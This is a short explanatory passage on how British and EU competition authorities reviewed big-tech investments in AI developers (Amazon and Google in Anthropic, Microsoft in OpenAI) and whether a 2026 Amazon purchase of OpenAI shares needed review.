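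In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not investigate the Amazon–Anthropic partnership further. Anthropic's British sales were below the £70 million threshold then in force, and the two companies did not meet the alternative test of a combined 25% share of a market. The CMA therefore never decided whether the partnership harmed competition. The threshold rose to £100 million in 2025, but Anthropic's worldwide revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so low British sales would be unlikely to prevent a new case. The CMA would still have to show that Amazon had gained at least "material influence" over Anthropic's policy, a lower standard than control.

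In November 2024 Britain's CMA found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft did have material influence over OpenAI, probably since 2019, but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to review.

The European Commission applied a stricter test to Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. EU merger rules cover an investment only if it gives the investor lasting control, and the Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained it. A holding of 5% to 6% in OpenAI would be very unlikely to meet that test unless it came with unusual rights. The Commission can still use its ordinary antitrust powers against an exclusive contract that harms competition, whatever the size of the shareholding.

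These decisions all came before February 2026, so they don't cover Amazon's purchase of OpenAI shares or the effect of holding large stakes in both developers. The equity letter doesn't show whether any authority had to review the purchase, because Amazon redacted the definition of the approvals it needed. In the United States, large purchases of voting shares generally require advance notice to the antitrust agencies. The agencies keep these notices confidential, so one of them could have reviewed the purchase without any public record.
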